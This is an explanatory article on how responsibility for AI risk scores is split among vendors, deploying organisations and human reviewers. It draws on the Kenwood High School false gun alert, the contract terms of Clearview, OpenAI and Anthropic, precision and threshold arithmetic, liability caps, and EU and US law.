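# Responsibility for AI Risk Scores Between Vendors and Deploying Organisations, and the Role of Human Review

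## Who is involved when an organisation acts on an AI risk score

An AI risk score is a number or category that software produces to estimate how likely a harmful event or condition is, such as a patient collapsing or an object in a camera image being a gun. Hospitals, police forces, schools and social services buy this software from specialist companies and act on its output. The seller's terms usually make the buyer responsible for how it uses the score and require a person to review the score before the buyer acts on it. When the score is wrong or someone handles it badly, the seller, the buyer and the reviewer may all have contributed to the result, and they seldom agree on how much each did. A false gun alert at an American school in 2025 involved all three within twenty minutes.

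### The false alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The school district runs gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, on footage from the more than 7,000 security cameras already installed across its schools. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

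At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged what Allen was holding and sent an alert. The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a liaison officer from the county police looked at the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. Under the district's procedure the matter should have ended there, since the safety office calls the police only about alerts it has validated.

At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer stationed at the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

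For what happened next the main source is the students' own complaint, which Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, retells. At least six police cars pulled up. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and found no weapon. None of the responding officers had seen the cancellation. (CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the district, the vendor and the students, who agree on little else, all put it well before.)

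Maryland's Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog for schools, reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to the local news outlet The Banner, the investigators counted 15 recipients of the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators said that zooming in on a phone this way could cause a user to miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed that message only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

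The district said that principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the software went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. They found that it had held only a few meetings on the alert system and had given no individual training. They also found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* highlights their warning that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

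The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, a finding Allen's family disputes. According to The Banner, the reason was that the software looks only at objects and does not use race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because software with no input for race can still make more mistakes about some people than others. Checking for this requires comparing error rates.

The vendor, Omnilert, and the district's superintendent at the time both said that the system had worked. Omnilert told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and routing it to people for review, and that the company's involvement ended once the event was resolved. Its spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, and declined to release the picture on privacy grounds. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture,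 told The Banner that it "looked like a bag of chips". The three officials evidently saw no gun in it either. After the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised to them and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", in a statement that appears in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

These statements are accurate if "the system" means the software plus the two minutes of review. But the officers who arrived at 7:23 were acting on the same alert, which reached them through the vendor's text messages and the district's list of recipients.

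### The parties

Omnilert is the *vendor*, the organisation that develops or sells the AI system (the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act). Baltimore County Public Schools is the *deploying organisation*, which uses the system in its own work (the "deployer" in the Act). The police department does not fit neatly into either category. The school district held the contract, worth $2.6 million over three years, but ten people in the police department received the alert directly, and the police acted on it. Often a second organisation uses a system's output in this way, and the contract between vendor and buyer may not mention that organisation.

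A *reviewer* is a person who must look at an output before or while somebody acts on it. Kenwood had two layers of reviewers. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and passed it on, and the three officials then cancelled the alert. Their cancellation was an *override*, a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. The principal was not a reviewer, because the district sends alerts to school administrators "for awareness purposes" only and expects an administrator with a concern to take it to the central safety office. Her call still affected the outcome more than the officials' decision did.

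The *affected person* is the person the score is about, here Taki Allen. Affected persons usually have no contract with the vendor and often do not know that the software exists. The score was not about Allen's three friends, since the software had flagged nothing in their hands, but the police handcuffed them anyway.

Two standard terms describe where the reviewer stands in the sequence. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. On paper, Kenwood had a human in the loop, because the safety office had to validate an alert before calling the police. For the alert messages, however, the district's reviewers were only on the loop. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the district had configured the software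 to notify administrators and police as soon as the vendor's staff approved an alert. The picture was already on other people's phones by the time the three officials decided to cancel the alert.

### Three meanings of responsibility

People use "responsibility" to mean at least three different things, so they often misunderstand each other when they argue about it after an incident.

One is a duty to take care beforehand, by testing the software, training the staff and keeping the list of recipients short. The inspector general's findings on training bear on this duty. A second is legal liability, the obligation to pay for harm once it has happened. The students' lawyers summarise such a claim in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials in the Circuit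 Court for Baltimore County. They asked for damages and for an order stopping the use of the software until the county and its schools have adequate procedures. They accuse Omnilert of negligence in providing its service. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

Whoever is answerable for a decision has a separate duty to explain it, to the person it hurt or to the public, and should be able to put it right. Julian Jones, a county councilman, asked for such an explanation when he wanted to know how officers came to approach a teenager with guns drawn over a bag of Doritos. The reply that the software operated as designed addresses the vendor's care in building it. It does not explain the decision to send armed officers, which the software did not make.

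The three can fall on different parties. A school board may have to pay for an employee's mistake although no board member was careless. An insurer pays without owing anyone an explanation. A vendor can promise to cover a buyer's losses from certain claims (an *indemnity*) without having had any say in the decision that led to them. The two parties to a contract can fairly easily agree on which of them pays. It is much less clear that they can transfer a duty owed to a student who signed nothing, and their agreement about payment does not give that student an explanation of why the police came.

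### How a score becomes an alert

Software of this kind produces a score rather than a direct "gun" or "no gun" answer, and someone has chosen a *threshold* above which the score triggers an alert. That choice determines how many errors of each kind reach the reviewers.

In an invented example, a hospital buys software that scores each patient's risk of deteriorating, meaning suddenly getting worse and needing urgent treatment. A nurse gets an alert when a score passes the threshold. The hospital treats 10,000 patients, of whom 100 (1%) will deteriorate. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the harmful condition is actually present.

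At its chosen threshold, the software has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it sends an alert for 80% of the patients who will deteriorate. Its *specificity* is 95%, meaning it sends no alert for 95% of the patients who will not deteriorate. Of the 100 patients who will deteriorate, it sends alerts for 80 and misses 20. It also sends false alerts for 5% of the other 9,900 patients, or 495 people.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
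|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The nurse needs to know a fourth number, *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct. It is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

which here is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495).

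About six alerts in seven are therefore false, even though the software is 95% specific. A patient with an alert is still about fourteen times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss 80 patients who were going to deteriorate. Accepting every alert, perhaps because of *automation bias* (the tendency to follow automated advice over other information, even when the advice is wrong), would mean treating 495 people for an emergency they were not having.

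Precision depends on the base rate among the buyer's patients. Suppose the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, runs on wards where 10% of patients deteriorate. Among 10,000 patients it sends 800 correct alerts and 450 false ones, and precision rises to 64%. A vendor that tested its product on such wards could accurately report 64%, but the first hospital would still get 14%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also shift between hospitals, which makes the problem worse. Calculating a buyer's precision requires both the buyer's base rate and the vendor's test results, so neither party can do it without the other's information.

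Whoever sets the threshold chooses between missing more cases and sending more false alerts. Suppose the hospital lowers it, raising sensitivity to 90% and reducing specificity to 90%. The software now catches 90 of the 100 patients but sends 990 false alerts, and precision drops to about 8%. Each of the ten additional patients caught comes with roughly fifty more false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are on shift and what they would otherwise be doing, which the hospital knows and the vendor mostly does not. Omnilert sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review because, as WMAR-2 News quotes it, "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Many parents would agree, but the harm from a false alert depends on what happens after it. In the hospital, a nurse makes an unnecessary trip to a bedside, whereas at Kenwood four teenagers were handcuffed.

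Guns in school camera footage are far rarer than deteriorating patients in a hospital, so even very specific software will produce mostly false alerts. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, gives two figures from the inspector general's report. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to the district required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. The students' lawyers read the second figure as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The software's precision depends on whether a correct alert means a real firearm, anything that resembles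 one, or anything worth a second look.

The students' lawyers say the alert reported a 90% probability of a gun on campus (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). IBTimes UK calls the same number a confidence rating, which may be more accurate. A score of 90% is a probability only if about nine in ten of the objects that receive it turn out to be guns. That is hard to believe here, because fewer than 1% of all forwarded alerts needed the police, but confirming it would require a breakdown of the alerts by score. A principal who sees "90%" on a phone cannot tell whether it is a probability or a confidence rating.

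The same product has also made the opposite error. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, and Omnilert's software was running but sent no alert. The company told Undark, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), that the shooter had not brandished the weapon in view of any camera running gun detection, and that it has since recommended switching detection on for every eligible camera where feasible. A vendor's figure for sensitivity can therefore cover only guns that such a camera sees. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that school districts typically license the software for only some of their cameras, at a yearly cost of $100 to $300 per camera. A district that saves money by covering fewer cameras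 lowers the sensitivity it gets in practice, whatever the vendor measured in its tests.

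## Reading the vendor's terms

An organisation that buys AI software usually accepts the vendor's standard terms by signing a short order form. In August 2026, the City of North Port, Florida, announced that it intended to renew its police department's subscription to Clearview AI. Its *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) includes a three-page order form and 27 pages of Clearview's terms and privacy policy.

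Clearview sells a face search engine. An officer uploads a photograph, called the probe image, and receives pictures of similar-looking people from a database of more than 50 billion images that Clearview has collected from the public internet. Like a gun alert, a result can lead police to act against the wrong person. Anthropic and OpenAI sell general-purpose language models that other companies build into their own products, so their rules can apply to a hospital through its software vendor.

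Terms usually come in several documents, and a buyer should first find out which one prevails if they conflict. Clearview's order form overrides its terms, and conditions a customer prints on its own purchase order normally have no effect. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, override the signed agreement.

### Permitted and banned uses

Clearview sells only to government agencies and their contractors, for official work such as criminal investigation. Every user must complete training first. Clearview provides the technical training, and the customer must add any policies and training needed for lawful use. The customer is responsible for everything its users do with the account and promises not to use the product in any activity that would violate a person's civil rights. A wrongful arrest can violate civil rights and so put a police department in breach of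 its contract with Clearview.

Vendors' rules for police work differ sharply. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including decisions to investigate, arrest, sentence or release someone. It also bans facial recognition and predictive policing, although Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban predicting, solely from personal traits or profiling, that someone will commit a crime. Police work is one of Clearview's main lines of business.

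A use clause makes the buyer responsible for staying inside limits that the vendor writes and interprets. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared such policies from 30 developers of general-purpose models and found 127 different restrictions. Only eight policies explicitly restricted medical advice, and seven restricted surveillance. Those counts date from April 2024 and have certainly changed, but a buyer still cannot assume that a use one vendor allows is acceptable to another. Klyman also found that the developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and seldom disclose how they enforce their policies.

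### Accuracy disclaimers and the duty to verify

In an affidavit attached to North Port's order form, Clearview's chief legal officer states that the company's algorithm has "consistently achieved greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A footnote limits the figure to particular categories of visa, border, mugshot and webcam photos. In the terms that follow, Clearview guarantees nothing about accuracy and warns that results in real use can differ from the tests, for instance when the probe image is poor or the database has few or no pictures of the person. If the database has no picture of the suspect, every face in the results belongs to somebody else.

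The affidavit and the disclaimer can both be true. Even a very low error rate can produce many false matches in a database this large. With 50 billion images, a system that wrongly matched one image in a billion would still return about 50 pictures of other people for each search. But the 99% figure is in a document that supports the purchase, and the disclaimer is in the contract. If the software performs badly, the city can rely only on what Clearview promised in the contract.

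The *duty to verify* follows from the disclaimer. Clearview supplies its results solely as an "investigative lead", and the customer must confirm them through further research and investigation before relying on them "for any legal purpose". This rule is sensible because two people whose photos the software wrongly matches will often look alike to an officer comparing the same photos, so the officer needs other evidence, such as where the person was at the time. The wording leaves some doubt about when the duty begins. An arrest is clearly a legal purpose, but an officer who knocks on a door to ask a few questions might not think of it as one. Clearview's separate code of conduct for users is broader and requires them to support all search results independently.

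OpenAI's terms are more general. The May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, the standard contract with business customers, makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also mentioned human review as a way of judging this. The 2025 clause does not, and the requirement for review is now in the usage policies. A version of the agreement dated 1 January 2026 has since replaced the May 2025 text. The clauses quoted from it by ConductAtlas, a website that automatically tracks companies' terms, match the older wording, but a buyer should read the rest of the new version before relying on the old one.

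OpenAI's service terms go further for healthcare. They include a general statement that the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Under the terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, users must always verify the information and must not rely primarily or solely on the output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital could easily infer the product's purpose from its name, but the terms leave the hospital with most of the responsibility if it acts on that inference.

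A duty to verify moves work to the buyer, as well as blame. The invented hospital from earlier, with 10,000 patients and 575 alerts, has to check all 575 to find the 80 that are correct. The vendor pays for none of the nurses' time. The amount of work also depends on the threshold. When the hospital lowered it, the number of alerts rose to 1,080, though the wording of the duty to verify would be the same.

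### Required human review

A clause can require verification without assigning it to a particular person. Anthropic and OpenAI both require human review for certain uses, but Anthropic defines it in far more detail.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Recommendations about an individual in 11 areas, including medical triage, credit and hiring | "High-stakes actions" in 12 areas, including medicine, housing and essential government services | Search results, before the customer relies on them for a legal purpose |
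| Who reviews | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A human | The customer |
| What review involves | Meaningful review, with authority to change the recommendation, before anyone acts on it | No definition | Independent research and investigation |

If the vendor had built the hospital's software on Anthropic's models, an alert that set a patient's priority for treatment would fall under the rules. A nurse would have to review the alert before the hospital acted on it and would need the authority to reject it. Someone would have to tell the patient that AI had produced the recommendation. The nurse, and not only the hospital, would remain "responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the hospital's decision. Anthropic cannot make a nurse pay damages to a patient, but it can warn the customer, limit its access or cut it off.

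These rules are recent. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explained that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to business-to-business use. Under that version, an alert that went only to a hospital's own nurses would probably have needed no review. The current version applies to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation, so a buyer who wrote a procedure to match the 2025 policy would now be in breach.

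Where the law permits, Anthropic exempts some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person concerned from human review. A customer can pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a health service or grant a public benefit without a person checking first. A partial approval or a reduced amount does not qualify. The exemption makes sense if review exists to protect the affected person, who loses nothing from a mistaken approval. The insurer or the public may lose money, however, and will need their own checks.

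OpenAI's wording has also become broader. A copy of its *Usage policies* printed in November 2025 bans automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The current version refers instead to "actions", which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The change probably reflects the spread of AI agents, which can submit a form or cancel an appointment without anyone making a separate decision. OpenAI doesn't specify who the reviewer should be, what they need to see or whether they must be able to stop the action, so a clerk who approves 300 outputs an hour might satisfy the wording.

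These clauses apply only to outputs that somebody receives. No clause requires a nurse to review the 9,425 patients for whom the hospital's software sends no alert, although 20 of them will deteriorate. A buyer who wants a person to look for missed cases has to arrange it separately.

### Warranties and indemnities

A *warranty* is a promise about the product itself, and the buyer can claim if the promise turns out to be false. Clearview gives none, supplying its product "as is" and disclaiming any warranty about accuracy, reliability or fitness for a particular purpose. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and disclaims all other warranties. How useful that warranty is depends on what the documentation contains. A hospital can check its own results against a documented sensitivity measured on a described group of patients, but not against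 a description of the features.

Clearview's indemnity covers the customer's losses from two kinds of claim by outsiders. The first is a claim arising from Clearview's gross negligence (carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake) or wilful misconduct. The second is a claim that the data used to train the algorithm infringed someone's patent, trade secret, trademark or copyright. The second kind does not include privacy claims, although a database of faces collected from the internet is more likely to attract those than patent claims. The indemnity also leaves out ordinary errors by the software, which a police department would most want it to cover.

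The same section of Clearview's terms begins by listing claims for which Clearview will not be liable, including those arising from a user's breach of the agreement. If an officer arrests someone based on a search result alone, the officer has skipped the verification that the terms require and may also have violated the person's civil rights. Either would be a breach, and Clearview could then refuse to contribute to the city's costs. The verification clause therefore protects Clearview as well as giving officers a good reason to check.

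OpenAI's promise to business customers also concerns intellectual property. It covers claims that the services infringe someone's rights and, for most business customers, claims that the outputs do. OpenAI withdraws the cover for outputs if, for example, the customer modified the output or ignored the safety features. The promise does not cover harm to a patient caused by a wrong output.

The customer's promise to OpenAI is much wider than OpenAI's promise to the customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's content, to any application the customer has built on the services, or to use of the services in breach of the agreement. For a company that sells medical software built on OpenAI's models, almost any claim by an injured patient would relate to its application.

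The review requirement adds to the customer's risk. A customer that automates a high-stakes action without human review violates the usage policies and therefore breaches the agreement. OpenAI may then suspend the service. The customer must also pay, without a cap, whatever OpenAI owes to any third party who sues over the breach, and it loses the protection against paying for indirect losses that the agreement normally gives both sides. A customer that carries out the review avoids most of these consequences but must still indemnify OpenAI for claims related to its application. Complying with the review clause doesn't shift any of the risk of a wrong output back to OpenAI.

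### The liability cap

Most vendors also limit the total a customer can recover from them. Clearview's limit is the amount the customer paid in the past twelve months. North Port's order form runs for two years from 1 October 2026 and sets a fee of $11,400 for the first year, after a 60% discount, and $28,500 for the second.

Suppose, as an invented case, that officers arrest the wrong man in March 2027 after a Clearview search, and the city pays him $500,000. If the first-year fee is all that the city has paid in the previous twelve months, the most it can recover is

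$11,400 / $500,000 = 2.28%,

which leaves the city to pay $488,600. In the second year, when the cap is $28,500, the share rises to 5.7%. The discount that saved the city $17,100 in the first year also reduced the cap by $17,100. At the full annual price, the city would have to pay fees for more than 17 years to match the loss.

To recover even 2%, the city would need a valid claim. It would have to find a promise that Clearview had broken or show that Clearview had been negligent, even though the city had accepted the software "as is". A separate clause also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and Clearview could argue that a settlement with a third party is such a loss.

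Clearview's cap applies even to gross negligence and makes no exception for indemnities, so its indemnity covers claims caused by its own gross negligence only up to $11,400. A court might refuse to enforce that limit. The wording is also unclear about when the twelve months begin. If they are counted back from the date of the claim, a city that was sued two years after cancelling its subscription might recover nothing.

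OpenAI's agreement uses the same period but specifies that it ends with the event that caused the liability. The cap applies to each party, with exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's unpaid fees. In practice, the exception for indemnities helps OpenAI more, because the customer's indemnity covers far more kinds of claim. If an injured patient sues the hospital software company, the company's claim against OpenAI is usually subject to the cap, but if the patient sues OpenAI, OpenAI can claim against the company without being subject to the cap.

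None of these caps binds the patient or the man the police arrested, because neither signed anything. Clearview and North Port cannot agree between themselves to limit what the arrested man may claim from either of them. He could sue Clearview for the full $500,000, but he would have to show that the law gives him a claim against it. The contract affects him indirectly because it can leave a small software company with a bill it cannot pay, and an injured person gains little from winning a case against a company with no money. Some laws also override terms like these, and a buyer cannot tell this from reading the contract.

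### Changes to the terms and loss of access

A buyer also needs to know how the terms can change. Clearview may change its terms at its own discretion. It needs the customer's explicit consent for a material change that harms the customer's rights, but other changes take effect ten business days after it posts them or gives notice. The clause then treats continued use after those ten days as acceptance of "the changes", without repeating the exception for harmful ones. A careful buyer would ask Clearview to confirm in writing that continued use alone never counts as consent to a material change that harms the customer's rights.

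The software can change too, which probably matters more for a risk score. Clearview reserves the right to add and remove features and to keep developing its algorithm. It promises reasonable notice only of material changes that negatively affect the customer's use, with exceptions for urgent cases. OpenAI will notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination.

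Suppose the vendor of the hospital's software lowers the alert threshold in an update, as the hospital did in the earlier example. The vendor could reasonably call this an improvement, because the software would catch ten more patients, but the nurses would have almost twice as many alerts to check. If the contract promises notice only when the service gets worse, the hospital might first learn of the change from its nurses.

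Vendors can also cut off access. Anthropic may limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI's agreement allows it to suspend access when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules or in a security emergency, without warning if necessary. Customers can appeal against OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policies. Clearview can suspend a customer for late payment, and it keeps the fees if it terminates the contract because the customer broke the terms.

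Suspension is the main way a model vendor can enforce a review requirement. But if a vendor cut off the hospital because its nurses had stopped checking alerts, the hospital would lose the 80 correct alerts along with the 495 false ones, and the patients the review was supposed to protect would have no alerts at all. A buyer that depends on a score therefore needs a procedure for working without it, which the terms leave entirely to the buyer.

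### How common these terms are

Several studies suggest that Clearview, Anthropic and OpenAI are not unusual. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Olga Mack, an affiliate of a legal technology centre at Stanford, compares AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online software in general. Her data come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Share of contracts that | AI vendors | Online software generally |
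|---|---|---|
| cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| commit the vendor to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Software vendors ordinarily cap their liability, so a cap is not a sign that an AI vendor distrusts its product. AI vendors differ much more from other software vendors in their warranties, and are less than half as likely to promise that the product does what its documentation describes. Only a third of the AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, which makes OpenAI's indemnity better than most. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts in the comparison, and the contracts a rating company collects may not be typical of the market, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

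*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms for six consumer chatbots: Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six companies made users responsible and liable for the outputs, and none accepted liability for outputs itself or gave any assurance of accuracy. The contracts included 21 documents. For each service, two readers separately answered 59 questions. They disagreed on 86 of at most 354 answers, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled the differences.

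Many careful readers missed or misread something in the terms, so a procurement officer with only an afternoon to read them will probably do worse. However, the study looked at consumer terms from a European point of view, and business customers often have separate contracts in which the vendor promises more, as OpenAI's do.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers separately marked the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and use, and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. The vendors generally gave users rights over the generated code and made them responsible for whether it worked and was legal. Treude also points out that when agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, the terms treat their actions as the user's, however much the agents decided on their own. OpenAI's current service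 terms likewise make customers responsible for overseeing its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

Together the studies are good evidence that standard terms put responsibility for outputs on the user. They cover coding tools, chatbots and a mixture of business software, but none is specifically about risk scores. They also don't cover contracts that large buyers had negotiated, which can be quite different.

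### Whether review clauses protect people or move risk

Vendors can argue that the buyer should be responsible for what happens because the buyer controls it. The hospital decides what treatment follows an alert, and a police department decides whether a search result leads to a phone call or an armed arrest. Clearview cannot see these decisions. If it had to pay for every wrongful arrest, officers would also have less reason to check the results, since someone else would pay for their mistakes.

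The vendors' case also rests partly on price, since a company that charges $11,400 a year cannot easily take on a $500,000 risk for each customer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because few customers would suffer such a loss in any one year. If one in 100 did, full cover would cost about $5,000 per customer. That is a lot to add to North Port's discounted fee but less than a fifth of the normal fee, so the city might well buy the cover if Clearview offered it.

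Vendors also tell Mack's readers, in effect, that firm warranties are hard to give because AI is probabilistic. This argument holds for precision, because a vendor that promised 64% would break its promise at any hospital with a lower base rate. It is much weaker for sensitivity and specificity. A vendor can measure both on a described group of patients, promise that it measured them honestly, and promise to tell customers when an update changes them. It can make these promises without knowing anything about a particular buyer's wards.

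Critics also start from control. Pandit and colleagues argue that an output depends on both the user's request and the model, which the company alone determines. The company also adds hidden instructions to the request. When an output is bad, the user can only change the request and try again. On this view, it is unfair to make users solely liable, since they can neither inspect nor repair what went wrong. The argument is strongest for the consumers the study examined. A hospital, by contrast, can test software on its own records before buying it. OpenAI expressly allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models, although it bans "unsolicited safety testing".

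A clause that makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs assigns the hospital the errors that human review could not catch as well as those it could. A nurse can reject the 495 false alerts, and if she accepts one without looking, the hospital can fairly be held responsible. But she cannot do anything about the 20 deteriorating patients who triggered no alert, and she did not cause the false alerts that take up her shift.

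A review clause can be a safeguard and still shift more risk to the deploying organisation than the review justifies. Anthropic's version has the better claim to be a safeguard, because it specifies a qualified reviewer with the authority to change the result. Under Clearview's terms, a supervisor must authorise each use, and an administrator at the agency can see every user's search history. These controls would help to catch an officer who looked up a former partner, but they are much less likely to catch an honest officer who believed a wrong match.

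It is harder to establish whether vendors check that review takes place. Klyman found that acceptable use policies are difficult to enforce and that developers rarely report how they enforce them. Anthropic monitors use of its models, but it sees the text that customers send and receive, which usually does not record a nurse's decision at the bedside. No public figures show how often vendors have suspended customers for failing to review outputs. Without such figures, it is difficult to conclude that the clauses change behaviour much beyond what a conscientious buyer would have done anyway.

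The false alert at Kenwood High School shows a different weakness. The review by the three officials who cancelled it would have met any requirement for "human review", even one like Anthropic's, which calls for a qualified person with the power to change the result. The failure came afterwards, when the cancellation did not stop the principal's call. The vendor's messaging system was part of that failure, but the review clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Clearview all place their duties on the customer.

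## Duties that the law fixes whatever the contract says

Legislation creates many of the duties that apply to risk scores. A contract between a vendor and a buyer cannot remove a regulator's powers, and a liability cap cannot bind an injured person who never signed it. A clause that seems to transfer a statutory duty to the other party may transfer only the work or cost of meeting it.

### Sorting the duties

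A useful test of whether a contract can change a duty is who could complain if nobody did the work. A vendor and a hospital can change the vendor's promise to answer support calls within an hour, because only the hospital could complain about a late answer. They can't change a legal requirement that the hospital keep the software's logs, because a regulator could complain and their contract doesn't bind the regulator.

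The hospital can still pay the vendor to store the logs, but it remains answerable to the regulator for them. If the vendor deletes them too early, the regulator will pursue the hospital, which can then claim its losses from the vendor, up to any cap the contract sets.

The test is harder to apply when a law expressly lets the parties reallocate a duty. It is also harder to apply because most of the duties attach to a role, such as manufacturer or deployer, so a company can acquire a duty through what it does, even if its contract describes its role differently.

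The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Adopted, but most apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026 |
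| EU AI Liability Directive | Nobody | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whoever takes the automated decision | In force since 2018 |
| US device law on clinical decision software | Vendors | In force, with new guidance from January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
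| US bank regulators' guidance on models | Banks | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable |
| US federal bills on AI developers' liability | Developers and deployers | Proposed |

### What the EU AI Act requires of each side

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote face identification, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and triage of emergency patients. They also include AI in products that already need an outside check before sale under EU product law, as much medical software does. The invented hospital's deterioration software would probably be high-risk as medical software if the hospital were in the EU. The gun detector at Kenwood probably would not be high-risk, because it identifies objects rather than people and school security cameras are in neither group.

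A provider, meaning the vendor, must meet and document several requirements before selling a high-risk system. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists them as a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, and measures for human oversight. The information for deployers must include the accuracy the vendor measured, which limits the effect of disclaimers in the vendor's terms. A vendor can refuse to guarantee the hospital 80% sensitivity, but it will have to state the sensitivity it found, and a regulator can act if that figure is false.

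*Article 26* of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's own duties. A contract can affect how a hospital carries them out.

| Deployer's duty | What the contract can change |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | The buyer can negotiate the instructions before it signs |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | The vendor can provide the training, but the hospital must assign the people |
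| Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it presents a risk | The vendor can supply monitoring tools and a contact for reports |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them | The contract can decide who holds the logs |
| Make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative | The contract can decide who prepares the data |
| Tell people that an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them | The vendor can draft the notice |

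The duty to follow instructions makes the vendor's instructions legally binding. If they require a registered nurse to confirm every alert within ten minutes, a hospital that confirms only half of them breaches the Act as well as its contract. Vendors therefore have a reason to write demanding instructions, since any departure from them becomes the buyer's fault. The Act lets a deployer decide how to organise its own staff when it implements the provider's oversight measures, but a hospital should check before signing that it can staff 575 confirmations.

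The deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor has its own duty to keep the logs, and the hospital may have no record of which alerts its nurses saw. A buyer that wants evidence after an incident needs a right to copies of the logs.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A confidentiality clause that required the vendor's consent before a hospital could report would conflict with this duty, and the hospital could not use the clause as an excuse for not reporting.

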